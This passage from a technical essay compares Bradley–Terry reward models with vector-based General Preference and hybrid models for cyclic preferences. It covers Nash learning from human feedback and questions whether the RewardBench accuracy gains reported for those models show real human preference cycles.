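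Bradley–Terry is a special case. If each output's first coordinate is its reward and its second is 1, the score becomes $r_A - r_B$. The outputs then lie on a straight line, and no cycle is possible.

With more coordinates, the model adds up the scores from several such planes, and with enough planes it can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of outputs. It also weights each plane according to the prompt. A model that reads two outputs together and predicts the winner can represent cycles too, but it must process every pair, and its prediction may depend on which output comes first. The General Preference Model processes each output once and then calculates the scores for all pairs.

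### Test data built to contain cycles

To show that its model can learn cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* builds cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings of language models' responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It selects sets of three responses to the same prompt in which A is rated above B on one criterion, B above C on another, and C above A on some criterion. It labels each pair using the criterion whose ratings fit the cycle. The four resulting datasets each contain 216 to 363 examples.

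These cycles arise because the criterion changes between pairs and the model is not given it. No person expressed them, and neither did the AI that gave the ratings. If the prompt included the criterion, an ordinary reward model could learn a separate score for each criterion, and there would be no cycle.

The General Preference Model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so the highest accuracy the Bradley–Terry models could reach was 66.7%. Three of the four came within about five points of that, though the paper compares their results with random guessing. The experiment shows that vectors can represent a cycle but single scores cannot, which already follows from the mathematics.

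An appendix gives two examples meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi, and the text suggests why some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C and others C to A. These evaluators are imaginary. The published ratings do not support a cycle either:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
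|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

C has the highest total and beats both A and B on more criteria than it loses. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, A has the lowest total and loses to each of the other responses on more criteria than it wins, so there is no cycle.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

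Most sets of outputs probably include some that are plainly better than others, even when the rest form cycles. But a General Preference Model with two coordinates cannot represent one output as beating every member of a cycle. The model places outputs on a circle, where each output beats only those within the half-circle on one side of it. The members of a cycle must surround the centre, so they cannot all lie within that half-circle. Four coordinates are enough for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every arrangement of a cycle.

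Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model avoids this limit by adding an ordinary reward to the vector score:

$$s(A, B) = (r_A - r_B) + (a_1b_2 - a_2b_1)$$

An output with a large enough reward beats all the others, however the outputs are arranged around the circle. The design is based on a theorem that any such pattern of scores can be split into a transitive part, which a ranking can express, and a purely cyclic part.

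For example, suppose A over B and B over C each score 1, and C over A scores 0.4. The transitive part is calculated from each output's average score against all three outputs, counting its score against itself as zero. A's average is $(0 + 1 - 0.4)/3 = 0.2$, B's is 0 and C's is −0.2. The transitive part of each score is the difference between the two outputs' averages, which is 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. Subtracting these from the original scores leaves 0.8 on each pair, a perfectly even cycle. The transitive part ranks outputs by how well they do on average against the others, much as the Borda count does.

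Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons, starting from two language models, and tested them on RewardBench and its successor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the better of two vector sizes where they tried both:

| Test and starting model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
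| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The hybrid model gained between 0.85 and 2.44 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. The General Preference Model had a smaller advantage, and it had no advantage on RewardBench 2 with Llama.

### What Nash learning returns

A model that predicts cyclic preferences does not give each output a reward, so the developer needs another way to train the AI system on it. Huang and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues with the best-known approach, Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game between two players. Each chooses a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each possible output, and each tries to have its output preferred to the other's. The aim is the policy with the best worst-case result:

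$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \Pr(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

The game is symmetric, so there is always a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Such a policy is the maximal lottery from the comparison of chatbot rankings, applied to outputs.

On a perfectly even cycle, it gives each of the three outputs a third of the time. For the uneven cycle among eleven annotators in the earlier example, it gives A 64% of the time, C 27% and B 9%. A comes up most often because the majority between B and C is the most lopsided of the three.

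If one output beats all the others, Nash learning always gives that output. It agrees with ordinary reward training when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because the output with the highest reward beats all the others. Both claims assume there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under both methods, that penalty spreads the probability over more outputs.

However, the two methods can disagree even when there is no cycle. In the five-annotator example, Nash learning gives A, the Condorcet winner, while a reward model fitted to all the comparisons scores B, the Borda winner, highest. A developer who adopts Nash learning to guard against cycles therefore also changes the aggregation rule on prompts without cycles.

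Reaching the equilibrium is also difficult. In the training method that Huang and colleagues build on, the language model writes five responses to each prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training raises the probability of the more successful ones. Their convergence proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but their experiments test policies from individual rounds, up to the third. When preferences form a cycle, the latest policy can keep moving from one output to the next even while the average converges.

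### Whether better accuracy implies cycles

The gains on RewardBench cannot come from predicting cycles, because the test has none. Each question has one better and one worse answer, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every question right. The same is true of most questions in RewardBench 2, which have one correct answer and three wrong ones.

Cycles in the training data could still explain the gain, if they distort a Bradley–Terry model and a vector represents them. But a vector also makes the model more flexible in ways unrelated to cycles. Removing the hybrid model's adjustment for each prompt lowered the smaller, Gemma-based version's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.63% to 56.49%, eliminating two-thirds of its lead over Bradley–Terry. The larger, Llama-based version improved slightly without the adjustment.

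The part meant for cycles may also carry some of the ordinary ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. It is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero, as they do when spread evenly around the circle. In one of their models, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), a little over half the greatest possible length, so the vectors lean strongly to one side. Outputs whose vectors all lie within one half-circle cannot form a cycle.

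Differences between training runs are another possible explanation. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports a gain of 7.44 points on RewardBench with Gemma-2B, over a Bradley–Terry model that scored 74.85%. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same language model and found a gain of only 1.23 points, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model scored higher, at 79.76%. The two Bradley–Terry scores differ by 4.91 points, which is twice as large as any gain in the table.

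Results from training language models are no clearer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares the General Preference Model with Bradley–Terry in four settings, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. After three rounds, the General Preference Model produced higher win rates in all four settings, but also longer responses. Once the benchmark corrected for length, Bradley–Terry had the higher win rate in all four. Huang and colleagues' hybrid model, when built on Gemma, had a length-corrected win rate of 43.00%, compared with 40.08% for Bradley–Terry under the same training method. On Llama, the rates were nearly equal, at 40.62% for the hybrid and 40.56% for Bradley–Terry.

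Better accuracy from a model that allows cycles would count as evidence of human cycles if the improvement appeared on those cycles. To test this, researchers would need to keep some groups of three outputs out of the training data and have several people's judgments on every pair in each group. They could then check whether the model predicts the observed cycles better than an equally flexible model that gives each output a single score.
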